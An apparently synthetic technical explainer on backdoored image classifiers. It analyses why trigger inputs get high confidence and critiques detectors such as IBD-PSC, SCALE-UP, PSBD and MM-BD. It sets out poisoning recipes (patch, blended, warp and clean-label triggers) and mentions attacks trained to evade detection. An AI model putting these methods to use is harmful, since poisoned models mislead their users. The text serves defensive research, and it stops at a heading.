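# Why backdoor triggers make neural classifiers overconfident

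## What does it mean for a backdoored classifier to be overconfident?

A backdoored image classifier is about as accurate on ordinary pictures as one trained without a backdoor. But when a picture contains a particular pattern, the trigger, the classifier assigns it to a target class chosen by the attacker, almost regardless of what the picture shows. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted such backdoors in classifiers for handwritten digits and traffic signs. They tested one by sticking a yellow Post-it note, the trigger, on a stop sign near their office and photographing it. The classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

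A backdoor attack succeeds if the target class gets the highest probability, even if that probability is only 40%. But backdoored classifiers often put nearly all their probability on the target class, and researchers have proposed several reasons. The trigger may be a shortcut, a feature so easy to use that the network ignores the rest of the image. Training may inflate the internal scores that the trigger produces. Or the network may learn the trigger early, so that the rest of training drives its confidence up. Testing these explanations requires deciding what to measure and what to compare it with, and published studies do not always make the same choices.

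### Logits, probabilities and the margin

For each image, a classifier with K classes computes K real numbers, the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that class. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits affect them (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026, *ADS-C*). The most useful difference is the margin, which is a class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes.

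If nine of ten classes have equal logits and the tenth leads by a margin γ, the classifier's confidence in the tenth class is 1 / (1 + 9e^(−γ)). This follows from dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the exponential of the leading logit.

| Margin γ | Confidence | Probability left for the nine rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |
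| 20 | 1 in 32-bit arithmetic | about 0.00000002 |

Raising the margin from 5 to 10 adds less than six percentage points of confidence, and raising it from 10 to 20 adds almost nothing. This is called saturation, and it happens because confidence is already so close to 1 that a larger margin hardly changes it. At a margin of 20, even the remaining difference is lost to rounding, because a 32-bit number near 1 cannot register an addition much smaller than 10⁻⁷, so the denominator comes out as exactly 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the threshold for this at 16.6, but it measures the lead against the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the rivals. With nine equal rivals, that lead is smaller than the margin defined above by ln 9, about 2.2, so the threshold for the margin is 18.8. In bf16, a 16-bit format, the threshold for the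 margin is about 7.7, so even the margin of 10 in the table would round to a confidence of 1.

Logits can distinguish inputs that have the same confidence. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) showed this in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, using ResNet-50, a standard image network, without a backdoor. They gradually altered an image to raise the logit of the class "radio", and continued after the confidence had reached 1. Three of the resulting images had top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, all with a confidence of 1. The highest logit for any unaltered image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52. They also raised the logits of two classes together, so that the top logit kept climbing while the confidence stayed near 0.6. A large logit therefore doesn't guarantee a confident prediction. The margin between the top two logits is a better guide, because it keeps growing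 in the first case and stays small in the second.

### What the training loss rewards

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the example's label. In the ten-class example, if the leading class is also the label, the loss is ln(1 + 9e^(−γ)). It is 0.059 at a margin of 5 and 0.0004 at a margin of 10, and in exact arithmetic it never reaches zero. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, or that probability minus 1 for the labelled class. Each training step therefore tends to raise the label's logit and lower the others, with a strong push when the network is wrong that shrinks as it becomes confident in the label.

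The loss still favours a larger margin after the network has the answer right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) noted that once an ordinary network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence. Eventually, rounding makes the computed loss exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues (2025) call this point Softmax Collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*.

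The loss formula does not account for whether the label is correct. If an attacker labels a picture of a frog "bird", the loss falls as the predicted probability of "bird" rises, just as it would for a picture of a real bird.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger and the attacker's label to the copies, and trained the network on the original images and the copies together. For handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough of a trigger. They tried all 90 pairings of a source class (the triggered image's true class) with a target class. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered test images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

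Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) explain why relabelling works so well in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*. A relabelled image looks like its source class except for the trigger, so the network can use only the trigger to distinguish it from correctly labelled images of that class. They add that the trigger should be sufficient for the target class but not necessary, because the network must still recognise target-class images without it.

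The usual measure of a backdoor attack is its attack success rate (ASR). *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) defines this as the probability that the network assigns a triggered test image to the target class, given that the image's true class is different. The condition excludes images that belong in the target class, which would count as successes even if the trigger did nothing.

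Attacks differ in how they apply the trigger. A patch attack overwrites part of the image. In the notation of Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, a method for detecting backdoors, an image x becomes

x′ = (1 − m)x + mu

where u is the pattern, m is a mask equal to 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Under the patch nothing of the original survives, and outside it nothing changes.

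A blended attack mixes the pattern into the picture as a faint overlay. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

with a key image k, such as a cartoon or random noise, and a mixing factor α between 0 and 1. The attacker can choose a small α for the poisoned samples, so that nobody notices them in the training set, and a larger one at test time. Chen and colleagues found that the success rate rises with the test-time α. Any confidence measured on blended triggers therefore depends on the strength of the overlay at both stages.

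Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, warp the image instead of adding a pattern to it. They displace its pixels by a smooth field F, giving x′ = W(x, F). To build F, they draw random displacements on a coarse k × k grid, divide them by their mean absolute size, multiply by a strength s, and interpolate smoothly up to the full image. They then clip the field so that no pixel takes its value from beyond the border. With k = 4 and s = 0.5, the distortion is hard to see. Networks trained this way tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warp instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore also trained on images with randomly perturbed fields and correct labels, which penalises a network for responding to arbitrary distortions. This step requires the attacker to control the training process, which Chen and colleagues' attacker cannot do.

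Clean-label attacks differ from the other families in the choice of images and labels; the trigger can take any form. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, which give the poisoned samples a false label, from clean-label attacks, which leave labels that a human checker would accept. Barni and colleagues replaced a fraction of the target-class training images x with x + v, where v is a faint ramp or sinusoidal stripe pattern, and left every label unchanged.

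The difficulty is that an honest picture of a bird labelled "bird" gives the network little reason to use the trigger. Turner and colleagues confirmed this: when they restricted the standard patch attack to target-class images, it exceeded 50% success for only one class, even with a quarter of those images poisoned. Their remedy was to make the images harder to classify before adding the trigger. One version searches for the small perturbation that most increases another classifier's loss:

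x_adv = the x* that maximises L(x*, y), subject to ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, and ε is small enough that a person still agrees with that label. Degrading the natural features makes the trigger the easier cue.

A poisoning rate can refer to one class or to all the training data. A clean-label attacker who poisons 20% of one class in a balanced ten-class dataset has poisoned 2% of the whole dataset.

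### Two labels, two senses of overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A classifier is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires a label, and a triggered input has two possible labels, the true class of the image and the class the attacker wants.

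Suppose an attack has an ASR of 99% and the network's mean confidence on triggered inputs is 0.99. Scored against the true labels, the network is right at most 1% of the time, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by at least 0.98. Scored against the attacker's labels, it is right 99% of the time and the gap is zero. Equal averages don't guarantee calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy at every level of confidence. Similarly, the 95% confidence in "speed limit" for the Post-it photograph is far too high judged by the true label, but close to the measured rate judged by the attacker's, since the network that Gu and colleagues trained with a yellow square as its trigger assigned 90.3% of triggered stop signs in their test set to that class.

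Overconfidence measured against the true label has practical consequences. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that should hand control to a doctor when its confidence is low. A triggered input classified with 0.99 confidence would never reach the doctor. But this kind of overconfidence is almost useless as evidence about the mechanism, because any attack that often succeeds with fairly high confidence will produce a very large gap between confidence and accuracy, whether the cause is a shortcut, inflated logits or early learning.

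Overconfidence is harder to show when confidence is measured against the attacker's label, and a backdoored network may well be calibrated by that standard. In dirty-label training data, the trigger always comes with the target label, so a probability near 1 for that label is a fair estimate. The network can therefore be well calibrated to its poisoned training set even when it is badly wrong about the true classes of triggered inputs.

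### Which inputs to average

Whether a gap appears also depends on which inputs enter the average. Imagine 100 triggered inputs, of which 70 reach the target class with a confidence of 0.99. The other 30 keep their true class with a confidence of 0.90 and have a probability of 0.05 on the target class. Three reasonable summaries of this network disagree:

- mean confidence over the 70 successes: 0.99
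- mean confidence over all 100, whatever class the network predicts: 0.963
- mean probability of the target class over all 100: 0.708

With an ASR of 70%, the network looks almost perfectly calibrated to the attacker's label if judged by the last figure, but overconfident by 26 points if judged by the mean confidence over all 100 inputs. The average over successes can't show whether the network is calibrated to the attacker's label, because it includes only inputs that the network assigned that label. It does show how confident the network is when the trigger works.

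The choice hardly matters for attacks that succeed 99% of the time, because the few failures can change mean confidence by at most about one percentage point. It matters much more for clean-label attacks, which can fail often. In Barni and colleagues' digit experiments, with "4" as the target and equal trigger strength in training and testing, the attack success rate was 23% when they poisoned a fifth of the target class and 69% when they poisoned two fifths.

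The definition of ASR can also introduce this selection. In a study of face recognition for access control, Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if its probability exceeded 0.85, and treated anything lower as "not sure". The threshold is sensible for that use, but it means that mean confidence over successes cannot fall below 0.85, however low the network's confidence is on the remaining inputs.

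### The clean baseline

High confidence on triggered inputs is also unremarkable if the network is just as confident about everything else. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had an average confidence well above its accuracy, with no attacker involved. More recently, Ullah and Khojasteh reported a median confidence above 0.99999 for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version. The median margin was 14.4, and a tenth of the images had margins above 21, past the point where 32-bit confidence rounds to 1 in the worked example. A confidence of 0.9999 on triggered inputs would therefore not be unusual for a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier. On CIFAR-100 the median margin was 5.5, so the same confidence would stand out more.

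The baseline also varies with the type of model. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image classifiers of the time, especially those that do not use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models tend to be underconfident on images like those they were trained on. There is no single "normal" level of confidence, so the comparison has to hold architecture, data and training procedure fixed.

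The most direct comparison is to run the same images through the backdoored network with and without the trigger, and measure both margins and confidences. A second control is to run the triggered images through a network trained on clean data, because a trigger can disturb even a classifier that has no backdoor. In the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, the yellow-square trigger lowered the clean network's average accuracy from 90% to 82%.

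Wang and colleagues use the suspect model's other classes as the baseline for the target class. For each class, they start from random images and use gradient ascent to search for the largest margin any input can produce, which they call the maximum margin. The method needs neither clean images nor knowledge of the trigger. However, the input it finds may not resemble any triggered photograph, so a large maximum margin is only indirect evidence of how confident the network is on the inputs an attacker would use.

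## How large and how stable is the confidence on triggered inputs?

The effect can be measured by comparing a network's confidence on images that carry the trigger with its confidence on ordinary images of the target class. Wang, Yao and colleagues (a different group from the one that developed MM-BD) presented such a comparison in *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* (2024). They reported an average gap of three percentage points for one attack, measured on training images. For test images, much of the evidence is indirect. Predictions on triggered images tend to stay the same under changes to the image or the network that alter predictions on clean images.

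### Confidence on the training images

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks in which the attacker can supply training data but cannot control the training process. In all six, the network was more confident on most poisoned samples than on clean training images of the target class. BadNets, from Gu and colleagues, uses a patch as its trigger, TrojanNN a generated pattern, Refool an artificial reflection, and FTrojan a change to the image's frequency content. The other two are the clean-label attacks of Turner and colleagues and of Barni and colleagues. For each attack, Wang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate in steps of 0.1 percentage points until the attack success rate passed 95%, then compared the confidences. The result also held for three variants of BadNets, one that poisons images from a single class and two that plant several triggers at once.

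As the poisoning rate rose for BadNets, accuracy and mean confidence on clean images stayed fairly steady, while the attack success rate and mean confidence on poisoned samples climbed. When the attack success rate reached 85%, mean confidence was 0.95 on the poisoned samples and 0.92 on clean images of the target class.

The difference between 0.92 and 0.95 is small. In a ten-class problem where the other nine classes are equally likely, these confidences correspond to margins of 4.6 and 5.1. Average confidence can also differ when confidence on a typical image does not. Suppose the network gives every image a confidence of either 0.99 or 0.30. Its mean confidence is 0.92 if 10% of the images are hard ones that get 0.30, and 0.95 if only 6% are. The network would then be as confident about an easy clean image as about an easy poisoned one. The CIFAR-10 network in these experiments classified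 only about 85% of clean test images correctly, so a tail of hard clean images would not be surprising.

The training average also overstates the target-class probability at test time. With an attack success rate of 85%, the network assigns 15% of triggered test images to another class and gives the target class a probability of at most 0.5 on each. The mean target-class probability over all triggered test images therefore cannot exceed 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925, which is below the 0.95 average on the poisoned training samples.

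Wang and colleagues' detector, DTInspector, gives somewhat stronger evidence because it depends on how the network ranks its training images by confidence. For each class, it takes the 50 most confident and the 50 least confident training images. It learns a small patch that changes the network's predictions for the most confident group, then applies that patch to the least confident group. In an ordinary class, the patch usually changes the predictions for both groups. In the target class, the patch tends to work by covering the trigger, which has no effect on images without one, so the less confident group keeps its label. The method separated clean from backdoored networks in 20 of 21 combinations of attack and dataset.

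The method can only work if poisoned samples are concentrated in the top 50. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 examples, 250 poisoned samples, 0.5% of the training set, gave an attack success rate above 90%. In a class of about 5,000 images, a random 50 would include two or three of them on average. The trigger therefore seems to move many images to the top of the ranking, even though the averages differ little. But the ranking doesn't show how much the images differ in confidence, and near saturation those differences are negligible.

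### A theorem that does not require high confidence

Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of their claim that an effective attack usually needs high confidence on its poisoned samples. Let g be the best classifier for the clean data and gₐ the best for the poisoned data, and let R be a classifier's expected loss. The attacker gives the target label t to a share a_z of the images in class z, and D_z is the set of those images. With high probability,

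R(gₐ) − R(g) ≤ C + 2 Σ_z a_z Σ_{x in D_z} |ℓ(g(x), z) − ℓ(gₐ(x), t)|

Here ℓ(g(x), z) is the loss of g on image x with label z. The term C depends on how flexible the family of classifiers is, on the largest possible loss and on the number of training examples. Wang and colleagues take a large left side as a sign that a high ASR is possible. If the losses before and after poisoning are close and there are few poisoned samples, the sum on the right is small, and they conclude that a highly effective attack is unlikely.

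The inequality doesn't explain why confidence would rise. It only sets an upper limit on the difference between the losses, so the difference can be small even when the limit is large. The difference is also an absolute value, so a fall in confidence counts the same as a rise. For example, if confidence starts at 0.92, moving to either 0.95 or 0.89 changes the loss by about 0.03.

The left side is also a doubtful proxy for the ASR, because R is defined as the average loss on ordinary, correctly labelled images. A stealthy backdoor barely changes the network's behaviour on those images, however often the trigger works.

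The derivation's most serious problem is that it omits the trigger, on the assumption that the trigger barely alters the image. Without a trigger, a share a_z of the images in a class would be labeled t, and the rest, which look just like them, would be labeled z. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network gives t a probability of a_z. If the attacker poisons 5% of the class, that probability is 0.05, and there is no backdoor. The network can be confident about poisoned samples only because the trigger distinguishes them. A theory of that confidence has to include the trigger, so the measurements of Wang and colleagues are better evidence than their theorem.

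### Confidence on test images

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) detects triggered test images by making five copies of a network with some internal parameters increased. It flags an input if the copies' average confidence in the original network's prediction is above 0.9. In a comparison of four attacks on CIFAR-10, the confidence on triggered images mostly remained above 0.9, while the alterations lowered the confidence on clean images below 0.9.

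Their detection scores also give a rough lower bound on the share of triggered images that keep high confidence. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged inputs that carry a trigger, and recall, the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags. Since precision cannot exceed 1, recall is at least F1 / (2 − F1). The lowest F1 score among the seven attacks in their main CIFAR-10 comparison was 0.942, so in each attack at least 89% of the triggered images kept an average confidence above 0.9 across the altered copies.

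Confidence on triggered test images is usually high, at least in these networks. It isn't necessarily higher than on clean images, since the median confidence for Ullah and Khojasteh's ordinary CIFAR-10 network was also far above 0.9. In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, triggered images differed from clean ones because confidence on them persisted when the network changed.

### From stability to margins

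A prediction changes when an alteration reduces the margin by more than the margin's original size. A prediction can therefore withstand an alteration either because its margin is large or because the alteration barely changes the margin.

Random noise makes the trade-off easy to write down. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and consider only the strongest rival class. For small σ, the margin γ changes by a roughly Gaussian amount with standard deviation σs, where s, the sensitivity, is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the pixels. The prediction survives with probability

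Φ(γ / (σs))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the ratio of margin to sensitivity matters, as these invented cases show. The confidences again assume nine equal rivals.

| Margin γ | Typical shift σs | Predictions that survive | Confidence before the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.69 |
| 15 | 5 | 99.9% | 0.999997 |
| 15 | 15 | 84% | 0.999997 |

An image with a confidence of 0.69 can be just as stable as one with a confidence of almost 1, and more stable than another image with five times its margin. Greater stability can come from a larger margin or from lower sensitivity, and there is some evidence that triggered images are less sensitive than clean ones. Hou and colleagues plotted the features in the last hidden layer of a BadNets network before and after brightening the pixels or enlarging the network's internal parameters. Both changes moved the features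 of clean images further than those of triggered images. The plots are two-dimensional projections, which do not preserve distances reliably, but they suggest that low sensitivity accounts for at least part of the triggered images' stability.

### Noise in the image

Before these detectors, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, had tested stability under noise. They made 250 noisy copies of each test image and recorded the class that the network predicted for each copy. If pₖ is the share of copies assigned to class k, their measure is the entropy

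W = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy of the predicted classes is zero if every copy gets the same class. With ten classes, it can reach about 2.3 nats, when the copies are spread evenly over all ten.

They trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes, with 15% of the training data poisoned and a patch in the lower right corner as the trigger. Noise, especially weak noise, rarely changed the prediction on a triggered image, and W was much higher on clean images. As a control, they pasted on a pattern that was not in the training data. Predictions on those images were not unusually stable, so a patch in the corner is not enough by itself to make predictions stable.

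Predictions also tended to be more stable under noise when the network had learned its trigger better, as measured by attack success rate (ASR). The correlation between average W and ASR was −0.58 across 79 pairings of a Fashion-MNIST network with a target class, and −0.77 across 17 cases on CIFAR-10.

Two features of the design limit what this shows about confidence. First, W uses only predicted classes, so a network that gave the target class a probability of 0.4 on every noisy copy, with the rest spread thinly over the other classes, would still get a perfect score of zero. Second, Grosse and colleagues deliberately stopped training their CIFAR-10 networks early, at about 60% accuracy on clean images, because they suspected that overfitting might affect the measure. The trigger worked on more than 99% of images in networks that had learned it well. Clean images probably have small margins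 in networks stopped this early, so almost any reliable cue would look stable by comparison.

Grosse and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on training on the trigger. They used Neural Cleanse, a backdoor defence that searches a trained network for a small pattern that sends every image to one chosen class. They generated such patterns for clean and backdoored networks and pasted them on test images. Every pattern sent all the images to its class, and the resulting stability was not statistically distinguishable from that of a real trigger. Universal adversarial perturbations, which cause errors on many images but not always towards the same class, gave no consistent result.

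Any pattern that reliably controls the output therefore seems to give stable results under noise, whether or not the pattern was in the training data. Stability alone can't show that poisoning inflated the network's confidence.

### Brighter pixels

In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) altered the image less randomly. They multiplied every pixel value by a growing factor and capped the results at 1, the maximum, so the image became steadily brighter and lost detail. At each step they recorded the average probability of the class that the network had predicted for the original image, which, unlike W, is a measure of confidence.

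The experiments used ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and two attacks, each with an attack success rate of at least 99%. BadNets used a 4 × 4 square of random pixels as its trigger, and ISSBA hid a different, invisible pattern in each image. As the pixels grew brighter, a network without a backdoor lost confidence on both clean and triggered images. The backdoored networks lost confidence on clean images, but their confidence on triggered ones stayed fairly steady. The same contrast appeared with a different architecture, VGG-19, on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset.

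The clean network lost confidence on the same triggered images, so the backdoored network's stable confidence must come from what it had learned about the trigger. A large margin would help explain this, because the trigger could then keep confidence high even when the rest of the image is lost. But the network must also recognise the trigger after it is distorted. Multiplying pixel values by 11 turns every value above 0.09 into 1, which makes most of a random square white or a pure colour. The stability therefore depends on how distorted the trigger can be before the network stops recognising it, as well as on how strongly the network responds.

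Hou and colleagues point out that multiplication does not change pixels at 0 or at the maximum, so a clean image made up of such pixels keeps its prediction however small its margin is. Conversely, a white trigger can vanish when multiplication turns its surroundings white, and the prediction then changes even if the original margin was large.

The stability also depends on how the image is altered. Guo and colleagues replaced the multiplication with increasing amounts of random noise. The modified test still detected BadNets images, but for WaNet and ISSBA it did about as well as guessing, or slightly worse. This suggests that a very large margin alone doesn't explain why those triggers were stable under multiplication, since such a margin should have protected them from noise too. Guo and colleagues speculate that invisible patterns spread over the whole image produce features that noise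 disrupts more easily.

An attacker can also deliberately remove this stability. Guo and colleagues trained a BadNets network with an extra penalty for predicting the target class on brightened triggered images. The attack still worked on triggered images that weren't brightened, and SCALE-UP could no longer detect it. But modest noise, which hardly affected the standard attack, sharply reduced this attack's ASR.

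The method can reportedly fail on simple datasets such as handwritten digits and traffic signs, probably because the network fits clean images so closely that its predictions on them are also stable.

### The kernel theorem behind SCALE-UP

To explain their finding, Guo and colleagues replace the network with kernel regression, a method that predicts by a weighted vote of the training examples. Each example's weight falls with its distance from the input:

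K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−2c‖x − xᵢ‖²), with c > 0

The probability of the target class is the total weight of the examples labelled with it, divided by the total weight of all examples. According to the theorem, if a triggered image is multiplied by a factor of at least 1, its predicted class becomes the target class as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones.

A short calculation shows how much this depends on the numbers being equal. Ignore the genuine target-class images, as the proof does. Let r be the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones, and let κ be the average weight of a poisoned sample divided by that of a clean one. The probability of the target class is then at least

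rκ / (1 + rκ)

With equal numbers, r is 1, and any κ above 1 gives the target class more than half the vote. In their proof, Guo and colleagues argue only that κ is above 1, but in their experiments they poisoned between 5% and 10% of the training data. At 10%, r is 1/9, and κ has to exceed 9 before this bound guarantees the target class a majority. For a confidence of 0.99, κ would have to be 99 with equal numbers and 891 at a poisoning rate of 10%. A kernel can produce ratios that large, because its weights fall off exponentially, but the theorem doesn't establish that it does. Even under its own assumptions, the theorem guarantees only that the target class wins, not that the confidence is high.

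The proof also needs a term proportional to t(t − x) to average to zero, where t is a trigger pixel and x is the clean pixel it replaces. This condition fails when the trigger is darker than the images it covers. For example, tripling a trigger pixel of 0.2 gives 0.6, which might be the brightness of the clean images at that spot. The brightened trigger would then look more like the clean images. The theorem is best read as an illustration of how a large group of similar examples can dominate a vote, since it does not describe the networks that Guo and colleagues tested.

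### Larger batch-normalisation parameters

Hou and colleagues left the image alone and altered the network. They worked with batch-normalisation layers, which most modern image networks contain. Such a layer standardises each feature a with a mean μ and a variance v, then applies a learned scale g and a learned shift h:

b = g(a − μ) / √(v + ε) + h

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying both g and h by 1.5 multiplies the layer's output by 1.5. Hou and colleagues did this to the last such layer of a ResNet-18 network, then to the last two, and so on backwards through its twenty layers.

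Hou and colleagues trained the backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, using BadNets, WaNet, and BATT, an attack whose trigger is a 16-degree rotation of the whole image. All three attacks had a success rate above 99%. At each step, they averaged the confidence in the original prediction over 2,000 test images. In a clean network, this average fell at almost the same rate on clean and triggered images. In the backdoored networks, it fell on clean images but barely changed on triggered ones.

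High confidence on triggered images after the alteration does not prove that their margins were large before it, because the alteration can raise confidence as well as lower it. If it simply made the final feature vector 1.5 times as long, and the last layer had no bias terms, every margin would grow by half. No prediction would change, and every correct prediction would become more confident. In practice, the enlarged outputs mix with signals that bypass the altered layers, and the balance between features shifts. The experiment does show that this shift hurts clean predictions but not triggered ones.

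### The theorem behind IBD-PSC

Hou and colleagues' theorem explains this differently and doesn't require large margins. They assume that the features at a given layer follow a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, and that the trigger changes the image very slightly. They argue that the target class's Gaussian must have the largest variance, because the trigger has to move features from every class into the target class. Far from the centre, the widest Gaussian always has the highest density, so every feature vector longer than some length M belongs to the target class. Enlarging the parameters lengthens the vectors past M.

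In a one-dimensional example, suppose an ordinary class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target class has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The point −10 is closer to the ordinary class's mean, but its log-density is about 28 units lower under the ordinary class than under the target class, because the ordinary class's narrower distribution has almost no mass that far out.

On this account, a triggered image keeps its prediction because the alteration pushes every image towards the target class, and the network already assigns the triggered image to that class. The prediction could stay the same even if the image's original margin were close to zero. If the theorem described real networks, we could therefore infer almost nothing about the original margin from the stability that Hou and colleagues measured.

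However, the argument has a gap. The proof that the target class has the largest variance requires triggered features to fall in the target class for all, or at least most, positions in feature space. If the trigger shifts every feature vector by the same amount, the shifted vectors also cover the whole space. If they all fell in the target class, the network would assign every clean image to that class too. If the condition holds only in the region that real images occupy, the conclusion about variances no longer follows.

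Hou and colleagues' results only partly fit the theorem. They scaled up single layers by factors of up to 100,000 and counted how many clean CIFAR-10 images moved to the target class. For BadNets, WaNet and BATT, scaling up most of the layers tested moved nearly all the images, as the theorem predicts. But when they scaled up the fifteenth layer of the BadNets network, the share levelled off at 29%. For Adap-Patch, an attack designed to evade detection, scaling up the first layer moved fewer than 1% of the images at any factor.

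By the theorem's logic, clean images of the target class should keep their prediction, just as triggered images do. When several layers were enlarged by a factor of 1.5, these clean images mostly lost it in the BadNets network, where only 0.2% still passed the 0.9 threshold. In the WaNet network, 69% passed. Hou and colleagues call it unexpected that the altered networks tended to move target-class images towards classes harder to learn. A general drift towards the target class may therefore explain much of the stability for WaNet, but it cannot explain it for BadNets, where triggered images keep predictions that genuine target-class images lose.

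### Dropout

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons, is normally used during training, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to trained networks in *PSBD*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without dropout and with 10% of the data poisoned. They then ran images from the training set and a sample of clean held-out images through the network three times each with dropout on, and counted how often the predicted class changed. The results therefore concern poisoned training samples, not triggered test inputs.

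Li and colleagues chose the dropout rate so that about 80% of predictions on clean images changed. At that rate, almost no predictions on poisoned samples changed in the BadNets and WaNet networks. In a network trained without poisoning, predictions on clean and poisoned images changed at similar rates.

Under dropout, almost all the clean CIFAR-10 images that changed class moved to the target class. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call "neuron bias". They propose that training biases some paths through the network towards particular classes. When dropout removes many of the features that identify a clean image, the network predicts the class that its remaining paths favour, and poisoning makes this the target class. A clean network also has a class it defaults to, and in theirs, about 60% of the clean training images that changed class moved to it.

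The supporting evidence is a comparison of the final feature maps of a clean image and the same image with the trigger. In the BadNets network, the maps differed clearly without dropout and became almost identical with it. This fits the idea of a fallback class but weakens the case for a large margin. If dropout erases the difference between the two versions, it erases most of what the trigger contributed. The triggered version keeps its label because, with dropout, the network gives the target label to both.

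On Tiny ImageNet, dropout sent most of the clean images that changed class to a class other than the target, yet poisoned samples still kept their prediction. A fallback to the target class cannot account for that, so the trigger's own signal must have survived the loss of neurons. This is the best evidence in these experiments for an unusually strong response to the trigger, though a response spread over many neurons would also survive dropout.

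Li and colleagues' detector uses the drop in confidence instead of the change of class. It takes the probability of the class predicted without dropout and subtracts the average probability of that class with dropout. Poisoned samples had small drops. A small drop doesn't imply high confidence, since a probability that stays at 0.5 gives a drop of zero.

They had first tried a more familiar measure, the spread of the top class's probability over repeated passes with dropout. They expected less spread on poisoned samples and found it for BadNets. For WaNet, the spread was sometimes at least as large as on clean images, and for Adaptive-Blend, a blended attack built to evade detection, it was slightly larger than on clean training images. For WaNet, then, the predicted class was stable at one dropout rate even though its probability could vary as much as on clean images.

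## Why does the trigger outweigh everything else in the image?

Adding a trigger to the corner of a frog picture leaves the frog visible. To label the picture "bird" with near certainty, the network has to give the trigger's few pixels more weight than everything that normally marks the image as a frog. According to the shortcut explanation, it does so because the trigger is much easier to learn than the features of any ordinary class.

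Wang and colleagues, who developed the MM-BD detector, attribute the trigger's dominance to how little it varies. Images in a bird class differ in species, angle, distance and lighting, but the trigger looks almost the same in every poisoned sample. In their account, this repetition makes the network overfit the trigger, which raises the target class's logit and lowers the others. They extend the argument to triggers whose pixels differ from image to image, because these triggers still share features in the network's internal representation.

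Fitting the labels in a dirty-label attack requires the trigger to override other evidence, which a consistent pattern does not do automatically. A poisoned frog is labeled "bird" but differs from clean frogs only by the trigger, so the network can fit both only if the trigger cancels the evidence for "frog" and still leaves "bird" ahead.

### A linear classifier

Wang and colleagues work out how much the trigger must contribute in a simple case, a linear classifier whose logit for class c is the dot product w_c · x of a weight vector and the image. They assume that after training, every example x with label y has a margin of at least some positive number τ:

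w_y · x − max_{c ≠ y} w_c · x ≥ τ

Now take an image x_s from the source class s, add the trigger v and change the label to the target class t. The poisoned sample is a training example like any other, so its target logit must exceed its source logit by at least τ:

(w_t − w_s) · (x_s + v) ≥ τ

The clean image x_s has the label s, so its source logit must be ahead by at least τ:

(w_s − w_t) · x_s ≥ τ

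Adding the last two inequalities removes x_s:

(w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ

The trigger alone must therefore favour the target class over the source class by at least 2τ. At least τ of this cancels the clean image's lead for the source class, and at least τ more gives the target class the lead it needs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the target class's maximum margin is at least 2τ, whereas clean training images are guaranteed a margin of only τ.

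The conclusion depends on some unstated conditions. The clean version of the image must have a margin of τ. This follows from the assumption if the attacker poisons copies and leaves the originals in the training set, as Gu and colleagues did, but not if the attacker replaces the originals. The trigger must also add the same values to every image. A patch doesn't do this, because the change it makes depends on the pixels it covers.

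The final inequality also compares the target class only with the source class. If no poisoned samples come from a third class, the assumptions give no lower bound on the trigger's advantage over that class. The bound on the maximum margin therefore holds only if every class except the target is a source class and the trigger on a black background is an allowed input.

### The margin of the triggered image

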